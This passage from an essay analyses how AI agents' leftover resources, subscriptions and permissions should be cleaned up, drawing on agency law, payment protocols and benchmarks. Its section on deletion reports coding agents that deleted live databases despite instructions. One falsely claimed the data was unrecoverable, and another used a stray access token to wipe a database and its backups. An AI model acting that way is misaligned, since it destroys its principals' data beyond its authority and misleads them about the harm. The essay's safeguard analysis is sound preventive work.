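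Keeping a bucket's name costs little. The watchTowr experiment, including storage and logging, cost a little over $400, or about $3 a bucket. Companies can also search their own systems for leftover references, and Splunk's *AWS S3 Bucket Security Monitoring* lists two rules for detecting computers that still contact a decommissioned bucket. Such rules cannot cover customers' computers, so a bucket that has ever distributed files to the public may be worth keeping indefinitely.

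### Measurements of AI agents

Neither the Flexera survey nor the watchTowr study reports resources left by AI agents separately. Several 2026 studies come closer, but none counts the machines and disks that agents leave in customers' cloud accounts.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study. It gave 12 infrastructure tasks to 18 combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The agents repaired servers, databases and storage systems, and a separate program checked the results. All 18 combinations left something unfinished. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of those on cleanup.

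The cleanup results come from only two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents passed 1 of 54 cleanup checks. They usually failed because they fixed the service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. In the other, they passed 188 of 432, leaving behind such things as installation files and outdated settings. The agents could not see the checks, so some may not have realised they were expected to clean up. No task used a managed cloud service. Gao and colleagues rightly treat the combined pass rate of 38.9% as a weakness in this set of tasks, not a general rate.

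The other evidence is less direct. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that disk use on a system running agents grew steadily as workflows finished, because nothing removed their container images, and the system eventually ran out of space. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of what went wrong when they delegated work to agents. In 1,017 cases, or 15.4%, the agent kept running or consuming resources without making useful progress. Those agents were still active, so the figure doesn't measure what remains after a task ends.

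A cloud provider or a large deployer could count these leftovers by checking a sample of tasks a month after they closed, much as researchers could count orphaned credentials. The retailer's $1,878 is an example of what one forgotten machine and disk can cost, but we won't know how often agents leave them behind until someone publishes such a count.

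## Subscriptions and payment permissions left open

The software trial in the retailer's final account becomes a paid subscription after two weeks, even if the retailer has withdrawn the agent's authority, disabled its keys and deleted the program.

### Why the contract continues

Under section 6.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an authorised contract that an agent makes for a named principal is between the principal and the third party. The agent is not a party unless it and the third party agree otherwise. The agent needs authority when it makes the contract, so ending that authority later prevents new contracts without undoing existing ones. For example, a tenant keeps a flat after the owner dismisses the manager who let it.

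A subscription can renew without any new act by the agent. When the retailer's agent accepted the trial, it accepted terms that let the seller charge $49 a month from day 14 until somebody cancels. Those terms treated silence as agreement, so the retailer agreed to the renewals through its agent even if each one is a new contract. This assumes that the agent had authority to start the trial, which is doubtful in this example. If it didn't, the retailer could still ratify the contract by knowingly continuing to use the tool.

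| Event after 17:00 on Friday | New act by the agent? | Does its authority on that date matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial converts at $49 a month | No | No |
| The subscription renews for another month | No | No |
| The seller raises the price under a clause in the original terms | No | No, though the retailer may be able to challenge the clause |
| A leftover program upgrades to a $99 plan | Yes | Yes |
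| A leftover program buys a second subscription | Yes | Yes |

The upgrade is a new agreement, so the seller would need to show actual or apparent authority, as with the unauthorised stock orders. If the seller couldn't show either, the retailer would still owe $49 a month under the old plan.

A recurring payment needs no action from the agent. *Take a recurring authorization*, a guide for sellers from the payment company Worldpay, describes a charge that the seller starts using stored card details, without the customer's involvement. The customer must have agreed to a standing instruction when first providing the card, and revoking the agent's credentials does not affect that instruction.

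### What the trial costs

Let Friday be day 0 and treat each month as 30 days. If nobody cancels, the number of payments by day d, for any d from 14 onwards, is:

payments = ⌊(d − 14) / 30⌋ + 1

The half-brackets mean "round down". The seller charges the card on days 14, 44 and 74, so by day 90 the retailer has paid 3 × $49 = $147. After a year it will have paid $588. Cancelling on the Friday costs nothing, but cancelling on day 15 may cost $49 because many sellers do not refund a month that has begun.

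Some sellers end a trial as soon as the customer cancels, so the retailer should export anything it needs before cancelling. Others let the customer switch off renewal on the first day and keep using the trial. With these sellers, the agent should switch off renewal immediately after signing up, so that a forgotten account costs nothing.

### When the agent signed up in its own name

The trial is harder to end if the agent signed up with its own email address, such as stock-agent@ the retailer's domain, and paid with a virtual card. A virtual card is a separate card number linked to an ordinary account, often with its own spending limit. Suppose the retailer deletes the agent's mailbox on Friday. The seller's reminder on day 11 bounces, and the seller charges the card on day 14. By the time someone in accounts asks about the charge, nobody has the password, and the reset link goes to the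 deleted mailbox.

The retailer may still owe the money. Under the Restatement, when an agent with actual authority makes a contract for an undisclosed principal (one the seller doesn't know exists), the principal is a party to the contract unless the contract excludes it. The agent is normally a party too, so the seller can also pursue the agent, but a program can't fill that role. If a software firm runs the agent and opened the account in the firm's name, the firm may be a party. If the retailer runs the agent, then under the instrument view the program is just the retailer's tool, and the retailer is the party.

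Missing the notices is a weak defence, because a seller can usually rely on the address its customer provided. The retailer should therefore keep the agent's mailbox open and forward its messages to a person until every account is closed. If the mailbox is already gone but was on the retailer's own domain, an administrator can often recreate the address and request a new password. This may be impossible if the address was at an outside email service. The retailer would then have to write to the seller, identify the account by the sign-up time, the agent's address and the last digits of the card, and ask for written confirmation of the cancellation.

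### Why blocking the card may leave the debt

Blocking a card does not cancel a debt owed under a contract. Suppose the agent had chosen a cheaper plan with a one-year commitment, paid in 12 instalments of $40. If the retailer blocks the card after three payments, it still owes the other nine, or $360. The seller could add a late fee if the terms allow one, or pass the debt to a collector.

The effect of failed payments on a monthly plan is less certain. Many sellers close the account after several failures and take no further action. Others keep it open and add to the bill until the customer cancels as the terms require. A seller that suspended the service would have a weaker claim to payment for later months, but the retailer shouldn't have to rely on that argument over a $49 subscription.

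Replacing the card may not stop the charges, because card networks offer services that send a customer's new card details to sellers that have the old ones. Blocking the card still makes sense if the seller ignores a cancellation or the charge is fraudulent. Otherwise, the retailer should cancel first, get confirmation, wait for any refund and then close the virtual card, because refunds normally go back to the card that was charged.

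### Who can rely on cancellation law

Most laws against hard-to-cancel subscriptions protect consumers, so the retailer can usually rely only on its contract. These laws matter more to a person whose AI agent signs up for a streaming service.

In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 on procedural grounds. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's briefing *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026), the decision brought back the original 1973 rule, which does not cover automatic renewals or trials that convert to paid subscriptions. The FTC announced on 11 March 2026 that it was considering a replacement and took comments until 13 April, but this early stage of rulemaking gives subscribers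 no new rights. Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) describes whether to include contracts between businesses as an open question on which firms might comment.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, an older federal statute, still applies. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) summarises the Act as requiring online sellers to disclose the important terms, obtain the consumer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Act does not define "consumer", so a business's claim under it would be less certain.

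Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026) reports that more than 30 states have their own renewal statutes. California's is among the stricter ones, and its latest amendments apply to contracts made, amended or extended on or after 1 July 2025. Someone who signed up online must be able to cancel online, and the seller must send a reminder at least once a year. The statute covers only individuals buying for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not protect the retailer. It requires advance notice that a free trial is ending only if the trial lasts more than 31 days, so even a consumer would not be guaranteed notice for this 14-day trial.

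The United Kingdom has passed more detailed rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They apply to consumer contracts made on or after 1 January 2027 (Legal 500, *U.K.’s Subscription Contract Rules Take Effect On January 1, 2027*, 2026). The government laid the detailed regulations before Parliament on 19 October 2026 and refused to add a grace period (TLT, *DMCCA Subscriptions Regime*, 2026). Subscriptions between businesses are outside the regime, according to Mondaq's earlier article, *UK Subscription Contract Rules Now Start In January 2027*. It also expected older contracts to come under the rules when they renewed, but the Legal 500 and TLT briefings refer only to new contracts.

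Under the British rules, the seller must send a consumer with a 14-day trial a reminder before the first full-price payment, as Mondaq's *No More Subscription Traps* notes. The consumer then gets a second 14-day cancellation period, starting when the trial becomes a paid subscription. A consumer who noticed the charge on day 20 could therefore still cancel and might receive a proportionate refund. The existing 14-day period, which Mondaq's *Subscription Contracts* says already covers most online sales to UK consumers, starts at sign-up and would have expired by then. If the seller doesn't give proper notice of the second period, the consumer can have up to 12 more months to cancel. However, the seller sends all these notices to whatever address the AI agent supplied.

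Since 19 June 2026, online sellers in the European Union have had to provide a withdrawal button for consumers. The button must remain available throughout the withdrawal period, which is normally 14 calendar days from when the contract is concluded (De Smedt, 2026, *New EU Rules On Withdrawing From Online Contracts*). Sellers may not require customers to log in to use it, according to Mondaq's *EU Introduces Mandatory Withdrawal Button For Online Consumer Contracts*. A consumer whose agent kept the account password could therefore still withdraw by identifying the contract.

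The button doesn't create a general right to cancel later renewals. For a 14-day trial, the withdrawal period ends at about the time charges begin. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Sofatutor* (2023) that a consumer normally gets only one withdrawal period for a free trial that becomes a paid subscription, but gets a second if the seller didn't clearly explain that payment would follow. Some countries go further, such as Germany, which has required a separate online cancellation button for most consumer subscriptions since July 2022.

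### How payment systems limit an agent

A spending limit can prevent some of these charges. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open standard, announced by Google in September 2025, in which the user signs a digital permission called a mandate. An open mandate sets limits for purchases the agent may make later, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. If the user is away, a purchase works as follows:

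1. The user approves the open mandates on a trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code with no AI model in control.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller signs the details of the sale.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that sale, using a key that the open mandates name.
4. The company holding the card details checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token. The seller checks the purchase itself.
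5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

For the software tool, the retailer could name the seller as the only permitted payee, set the maximum at $49 and allow one payment. For repeated purchases, it could also set a frequency, such as monthly, and a total budget. The checking system must then add each new payment to all earlier ones and refuse it if the total exceeds the budget. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50, so a program could confuse dollars with cents and set the limit 100 times too high or too low.

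AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. Expiry doesn't limit the payment date, because a closed mandate can schedule payment for a later day. A retailer that wants no payment after Friday should therefore set both an expiry time and a latest payment date.

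The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, is simpler. The original version of its delegated payment specification limits each payment token to one use, with a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. An agent can use such a token for a single purchase, but not as a budget for a month of orders.

Mastercard promotes a related system, Verifiable Intent, which links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in one record. According to the project's description on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the agent's final signed approval expires after about five minutes. This leaves little time to misuse a stolen approval, but the user's broader instructions may remain valid much longer.

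Methods for withdrawing permission early are less developed. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent offer a way to manage active mandates, which is a problem if the agent has crashed. EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, has drafted a shared service for recording what a consumer has permitted and checking it before, during and after a payment. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out that a customer might change or revoke instructions between purchases. A shared record would let payment companies see the change without relying on the agent to report it.

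### What expiry ends and what it leaves

Suppose the retailer's open payment mandate expires at 17:00 on Friday, with the trial still active.

| Item | Effect of the mandate's expiry |
|---|---|
| New purchases by the agent under the mandate | The payment company should refuse them |
| Payments already made | They stand, and expiry does not produce a refund |
| Renewal charges to a card the seller has stored | They may continue under the separate standing instruction |
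| The subscription contract | It continues until someone ends it under its terms |
| The account and any data in it | They remain with the seller |

The outcome in the third row depends on what the seller received at sign-up. AP2 ties a payment token to one transaction, so a seller holding only that token shouldn't be able to use it again on day 14. The charge would fail, but the contract would remain and the seller could send a bill for $49. If the agent gave the seller ordinary card details and agreed to recurring payments, the charge could succeed two weeks after the mandate expired. AP2's recurrence limit doesn't prevent this, because it limits how often the agent may reuse the mandate, not how often a seller may charge a stored card.

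The mandate could still help the retailer in a dispute. If it allowed one payment of up to $49, it would be good evidence that the retailer had not authorised the agent to agree to monthly charges. The evidence would be stronger if the seller had seen that limit before accepting the sign-up. But under AP2, the payment companies normally see the payment mandate, while the seller sees a separate mandate covering the goods. The retailer should therefore put "one month only, no renewal" in the purchase terms as well as in the payment limit.

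## Who must clean up, and with what authority

The retailer's AI agent loses its authority at 17:00 on Friday, when it holds the fullest record of what the task created. If the retailer revokes the agent's credentials then, the agent cannot delete the nightly job, stop the rented machine or cancel the software trial, and somebody has to find them all from logs. If the retailer leaves the credentials in place until the agent reports that it has finished, the agent can still order stock and rent machines, though no work requires either.

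Human agents present the same difficulty. The law usually ends most of their authority and lets a small part continue.

### Authority to prevent harm

Article 2.2.10(2) of the UNIDROIT Principles lets an agent whose authority has ended carry out acts "necessary to prevent harm to the principal's interests". In the illustration, an agent buys perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died. The agent may still resell the goods or store them in a suitable warehouse.

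The rule applies however the authority ended, including by revocation. By analogy, it would probably let the retailer's agent withdraw the order it sent at 16:59 if the retailer no longer wants it, because the supplier might book the order within minutes. The rule less clearly lets the agent accept a $300 restocking charge for goods already delivered, because the retailer could decide that itself on Monday.

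Article 20 of UNIDROIT's *Convention on Agency in the International Sale of Goods* (1983) contains nearly the same rule but also covers the interests of the principal's successors. The treaty could take effect only after ten countries joined, and LegaCarta's database entry, *Convention on Agency in the International Sale of Goods* (1983), lists no date on which it took effect. Both texts permit the agent to act, but neither clearly requires it to. UNIDROIT's *Explanatory Report* (2021) on the treaty describes the agent as authorised, "and some would suggest under a duty", to protect the principal.

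German law does impose a duty, but in fewer situations. Under section 672 of the Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another* (2021), an agent's task normally continues after the principal dies or becomes incapacitated. If the death or incapacity does end the task, and delay would be dangerous, the agent must carry on until the principal's heir or representative can make other arrangements. Under section 673, if the agent dies, the agent's heir must tell the principal promptly and, if delay would be dangerous, continue the work until the principal can take over. As with the duty to account, section 675 extends both rules to most paid work.

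Neither section covers revocation, presumably because a principal who can revoke can also handle the consequences. The Swiss rule, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), covers bankruptcy as well as death and incapacity. It requires the agent, or the agent's heir or representative, to continue whenever stopping would endanger the principal's interests.

Two other German rules are useful for cleanup. Section 671 requires an agent who quits to give the principal time to make other arrangements or pay for the resulting loss, unless there is a compelling reason to leave early. A software firm that closed its agent service on an hour's notice, with customers' jobs still running, could face a claim for such losses. Section 665 requires an agent who wants to depart from instructions to tell the principal first and wait for a decision, unless waiting is dangerous.

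Most of these rules are for emergencies, though, and a forgotten disk that costs $50 a month is hardly one. Partnership law has a broader rule that covers routine cleanup.

### Winding up a partnership

A partner in a business can normally bind the firm as its agent. Under section 38 of the United Kingdom's *Partnership Act 1890*, that authority continues after the firm dissolves, but only as far as necessary to wind up its affairs and complete unfinished transactions.

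In *Thomas Flohr v Frontiers Capital I Limited Partnership*, Lady Justice Asplin (2024) considered how far this authority extends. A partnership stopped trading in 2010, repaid its investors' capital and appeared to have nothing left to do. In 2021 its managing partner sued a man who had been in a joint venture with the partnership, over events between 2002 and 2005. Asplin held that winding up is incomplete while the firm still has an outstanding asset, which can include a legal claim, even if the person in charge believes the work is finished. A step in winding up is "necessary" if it is reasonably required in the circumstances. Pursuing a claim that has very little chance of success, or would cost more than it could recover, would probably fail that test.

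The same reasoning applies to what an AI agent leaves behind. If someone finds the retailer's second machine a month after everyone has accepted the final account, the cleanup was never complete, and somebody still needs authority to delete it.

Section 38 gives partners a power without adding to their duties. It doesn't allow new bargains or require partners to finish everything they started. In *Boghani v Nathoo*, which Asplin discusses, a dissolved firm had two large hotel developments under way. The court decided that the firm did not need to complete them, because it could transfer the contracts to somebody else. An AI agent halfway through moving a database can likewise hand the job to a person or another agent.

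A winding-up power with no end date can be dangerous. In *Dickson v National Bank of Scotland*, a law firm had deposited a trust's money and then dissolved in 1896. Eight years later, a former partner signed the firm's name, collected the money and embezzled it. The court held that the bank had been entitled to pay him because collecting the deposit was part of the firm's unfinished business.

American partnership law adds some safeguards. Iowa Legislature's *Right to wind up partnership business* (2011) bars a partner who left the firm wrongfully from winding up its business, and lets a court supervise the winding up for good cause. If every partner has died, the legal representative of the last survivor may wind up the business. Whoever does so may settle its debts, transfer its property and preserve it for a reasonable time. The official comment in Maine Legislature's *An Act To Establish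 the Uniform Partnership Act* adds that partners' duties of care and loyalty continue during winding up.

### A wind-up permission

These rules can serve as a model for a wind-up permission, which is a narrow, time-limited permission to finish, hand over or remove what a task created. The retailer would write it before the task begins and switch it on at 17:00 on Friday.

| Term | Legal model | The retailer's version |
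|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Section 38 covers winding up and unfinished transactions only | Act only on items that this task created or acquired |
| New commitments | Partners may not make new bargains | No orders, rentals, sign-ups or renewals |
| Doubtful cases | German agents must ask and wait unless delay is dangerous | Pause the item and ask; never delete the only copy of anything |
| Duration | German agents continue until somebody else can take over | One hour, which only a person can extend |
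| Supervision | A court can supervise an American winding up | The retailer's staff can see each action and stop it |
| Exclusion | A partner who left wrongfully may not take part | No permission if the retailer suspects theft or misuse of the agent's credentials |

The permission should list allowed actions instead of repeating the law's phrase "necessary to prevent harm". A human agent who interprets that phrase too broadly may have to pay damages, which encourages caution. A program doesn't face that deterrent, and a model that misreads the situation could treat almost any action as preventing harm. The program should refer unforeseen emergencies to a person on call. If nobody could respond in time, the retailer can approve specific emergency measures in advance, such as moving data off a failing disk.

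Switching on the permission must also switch off the agent's ordinary powers. This is fairly easy for the rented machine, because large cloud providers let a customer grant the power to stop or delete resources without the power to create them. The supplier's key is harder to restrict, because the same key may both place and cancel orders. The retailer could put an intermediary in front of it that passes on only cancellations, or the purchasing manager could cancel any orders herself. It also helps if the agent identifies itself as an agent, as South recommends, because a supplier cannot restrict it to cancellations without being able to tell it apart from the purchasing manager.

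### The order of the steps

With the permission in place, the cleanup would run as follows:

1. Take no new work. At 17:00 the retailer replaces the agent's ordinary permissions with the wind-up permission, and the agent pauses the nightly job and tells its subagent to stop.
2. List everything the task created, acquired or requested, including the second machine whose status is unknown.
3. Cancel or transfer unfinished work. The agent deletes the nightly job, switches off renewal of the trial and passes any unresolved stock mismatches to a named employee.
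4. Hand over the final account, the notes and any files the retailer lacks. An employee confirms that the files open.
5. Release what nobody needs. The agent stops the machine but leaves the disk until the retailer has decided about it.
6. Notify the supplier and the other third parties that the agent's work has ended, and tell them whom to contact about anything outstanding. They should already know the end date.
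7. Have another party revoke the wind-up permission and every remaining credential. The retailer's administrator does this, so the result does not depend on the agent's own report.
8. Check from outside. Someone compares the account with the providers' inventories, tries the old credentials and looks for late effects.

Some steps can overlap. For example, the agent can export its notes while it waits for the software seller to confirm the cancellation. But several steps depend on an earlier one, as the table shows.

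| Mistaken order | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| List before stopping new work | The agent completes its list at 17:02, and the subagent rents a machine at 17:03 that appears nowhere on it |
| Release before cancelling | A program that replaces failed machines sees that one has gone and rents another |
| Release before handing over | The agent deletes the disk before anyone discovers that the new database lacks 4,000 records |
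| Notify before cancelling | The supplier, told that the agent has no authority, refuses its request to withdraw the 16:59 order |
| Revoke before cancelling | The trial stays open because nobody else has the password |
| Check before revoking | The inventory is clean at 17:40, but a subagent with a live token creates something at 17:45 |

The agent should not carry out the final revocation itself. If it deletes its own credential too early, it can't finish the cleanup list or report what went wrong. If the deletion fails, others may have only the agent's statement that it succeeded.

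Help Net Security's piece on retiring agents proposes that the closing record show when somebody disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came later, something is still running. This check requires logs from the services that received the actions, because the agent's own log may end when the agent stops.

The only good reason to revoke the agent's credentials before cleanup is a suspicion that someone has stolen them. In that case, the retailer should disable them immediately and leave the cleanup to a person. The machine and its disk cost about $21 a day, so waiting over a weekend costs little, whereas a thief with the supplier key could place a $30,000 order in seconds.

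### When the agent has crashed

An agent that crashes at 16:30 can't carry out any of these steps. Someone could restart it, but the new copy may have lost the early part of the task and could create a second set of resources while trying to resume. Starting with the deployer is safer. The deployer's position resembles that of the heir in section 673, so the deployer should tell the principal what has happened and deal with anything urgent until the principal can decide about the rest.

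The deployer needs three things in place before the crash:

- a log of the agent's actions that the agent did not keep itself;
- separate administrator access to each account, so that the agent's password is not the only one;
- a named person on duty, or another program with its own wind-up permission.

A lease can stop the machine without any of these, but someone still has to cancel the trial and answer the supplier's questions. The person on duty should start with whatever is due soonest. For the retailer, that is the 02:00 job, since the trial can wait several days.

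If the deployer is a software firm that has gone out of business, its liquidator might eventually help, but probably not in time. The retailer then has to act for itself, which it can do only if it owns the accounts. A retailer that rents an AI agent should therefore open the cloud and supplier accounts in its own name and give the firm limited access.

### Deleting something that somebody still needs

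So far the main danger has been that an agent leaves too much behind, but an agent ordered to leave nothing can do far more damage in a few seconds.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. In April 2026, Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses, described a similar loss. A coding agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups with one request to the cloud provider. The provider later recovered the data.

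These cases show that a written instruction may fail to prevent a deletion, and that an agent's permission to delete can cover much more than anyone intended. Both are reasons to enforce the wind-up permission outside the model and to keep backups where the agent can't delete them. Neither agent was cleaning up after a finished task, so the cases don't show how often a cleanup deletes the wrong thing.

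Cleanup can also remove something that looks idle but supports other work. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record, which a separate renewal system reads every Monday. If somebody deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps running and sends a quote based on old information. The renewal system would not appear in the agent's own task list. The person cleaning up should therefore check which programs read the agent's output, as well as what the agent created.

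The retailer's disk is a simple case to work through. Keeping it for another month costs $50. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it holds the only copy of records worth $20,000. The expected cost of deleting it is then 0.01 × $20,000 = $200, four times the cost of keeping it. In general, with p as the chance that the data is irreplaceable, L as the loss and c as the cost of keeping it for the period, it pays to keep the disk when:

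p × L > c

For the retailer, deletion is better when the chance of a unique copy is below $50 / $20,000, or 0.25%. If a record-by-record comparison with the new database reduces that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss from deletion falls to $20, so deletion becomes the better choice.

The machine, by contrast, costs $576 over a 30-day month and will hold nothing unique once somebody has copied any temporary storage to the disk. The best choice on Friday is therefore to stop the machine after that copy, keep the disk and ask the retailer what it wants. The question should be specific, such as "Does anyone need the old stock records on disk-31 before we delete them on 30 November?", because an automated message about "unused storage" is easy to ignore.

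If nobody answers within the month, the retailer should recalculate. The fact that no program or person missed the records for thirty days is some evidence that nobody needs them, but it is weak evidence if the records matter only at the end of the tax year. The estimate also leaves out the risk of keeping data. If the disk holds customers' addresses, someone could steal them, so the retailer should restrict access while it decides and add the expected cost of a leak to the c side of the formula.

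### Why anyone owes a duty to clean up

The legal texts mostly allow cleanup and require it only in limited cases. There are moral reasons for somebody to do it even where no law covers it. These reasons all face the objection that an AI agent can't bear duties. It has no money to compensate anyone, a penalty would mean nothing to it, and the retailer may have deleted it before anybody complains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* takes a similar position when it describes agents as "planning" or "negotiating" but denies implying that they have human-like intent or moral agency.

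One reason is that whoever creates a hazard should remove it. A person who digs a trench across a path should fence it or fill it in, even if the digging was lawful and careful. A live nightly job is also a hazard, because it may lead a supplier to pack and ship goods that nobody wants. Whether an agent can have duties matters little here. The deployer chose to run an agent that could create jobs, so the deployer has to clean them up, just as a contractor has to fill a trench dug with its excavator. Other parties may have contributed, such as a principal who gave a vague instruction or a developer whose model tends to leave jobs running. That is a reason to share the cost, but the deployer is usually best placed to act.

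A duty to clean up can also come from agreeing to do the task. A builder who agrees to fit a kitchen has normally also agreed to take away the rubble. An AI agent promises nothing, so the objection holds for the agent itself. It doesn't excuse a software firm that sold the agent's services, because the firm made the promise and chose to use software to keep it. But when the retailer runs its own agent, nobody has promised the retailer anything, and any duty to the supplier has to come from the hazard.

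The last reason is knowledge. If only one person knows of a gas leak, that person should report it, whoever caused it. This reason seems to fit the AI agent best, since the agent may hold the only record of the software trial. It also faces the strongest objection, because a line in a program's memory doesn't make any person aware of the trial, and a deployer can hardly have a duty to cancel something it has never heard of. But the deployer chose to run a system whose actions nobody else could see. The argument therefore supports an earlier duty to keep a log outside the agent from the start, so that the information is never stored only in the agent.

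In each case the agent can do the work while a person or organisation owes the duty. Someone who believes that AI systems may one day bear duties could accept the same arrangement. A duty on the agent would be no reason to release the deployer, just as a builder who hires a careful assistant is still responsible for clearing the site.

### Dividing the work

The agent should do the listing, exporting and routine cancelling, because it has the details and can work quickly. It should not decide alone to destroy anything irreplaceable, extend its own permission or certify that the job is complete.

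The deployer should be responsible for the result. It issues the wind-up permission, keeps the outside log, arranges the final check and takes over if the agent crashes. It has these duties because it decides what the agent can do and is often the only party able to see what the agent did.

The principal decides what to keep and answers the agent's questions. It should also notify the suppliers it introduced to the agent and pay for what it authorised. If it ignores three clear messages about the disk, it has little reason to blame the deployer for another $150 in charges. When the retailer runs its own agent, it has the deployer's duties as well.

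The provider is the least likely to know that a task has ended, and it shouldn't guess which data a customer needs. It should make cleanup possible by offering complete inventories, expiry dates, separate permissions for creating and deleting, and reliable confirmation. But it earns money from forgotten machines, so its incentive to offer these things is mixed. Large customers could insist on them by contract, but a small retailer probably can't, which is an argument for common standards.

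How much a deployer can do also depends on where the leftover is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. The retailer can delete a job directly in its own cloud account, but it may need the operator of a shared trading platform to apply the platform's rules. If a subagent left a job with an unknown company on the open internet, the retailer may only be able to ask for its removal, cut off the credentials and payments that support it, and keep proof that it asked. It would be unfair to demand more, though a deployer that expects this problem should consider carefully whether to let its agent deal there.

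When responsibility is shared, the software firm and the retailer may each assume that the other has cancelled the trial. Their contract should name one party for each kind of leftover and set a deadline. A useful default is for whoever controls the account to cancel it and for the deployer to check that this was done.

### What AI developers' published rules require

Some AI developers' published guidelines for model behavior cover an agent's side effects. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. It also says that a long-running agent should work within an agreed scope that includes a shutdown timer or an equivalent limit. When that limit is reached, the agent should bring its activities to an orderly end unless somebody renews the scope, much like a lease on the whole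 task. A companion article, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

Anthropic's rules rely more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude models to stay within what people have asked and authorised them to do, and to take special care before destructive actions. If a model notices that a process is still running without any human being aware of it, the document encourages the model to close the work down in an orderly way or seek human attention. That would apply to a nightly reorder job that nobody at the retailer knows about.

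These rules support the same habits as a wind-up permission, but they are too general to tell an agent which disk to keep or who should receive the supplier's messages. The deployer still has to provide those details. The rules also describe what the developers intend, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. The low cleanup scores in InfraBench, which included Claude models, are some reason for caution.

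Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude to a trusted professional. Society gives senior professionals discretion partly because they can lose their licences, face lawsuits and bear the consequences of bad decisions, and none of this applies to Claude. The objection is sound about the model, but it matters less for cleanup, because the deployer can be sued and can limit the discretion it hands over. It still means that a deployer should not rely on a model's good judgement where a fixed limit would work. If the agent has no permission to delete the disk, the retailer's records are safe from the agent even if the model misjudges their value.
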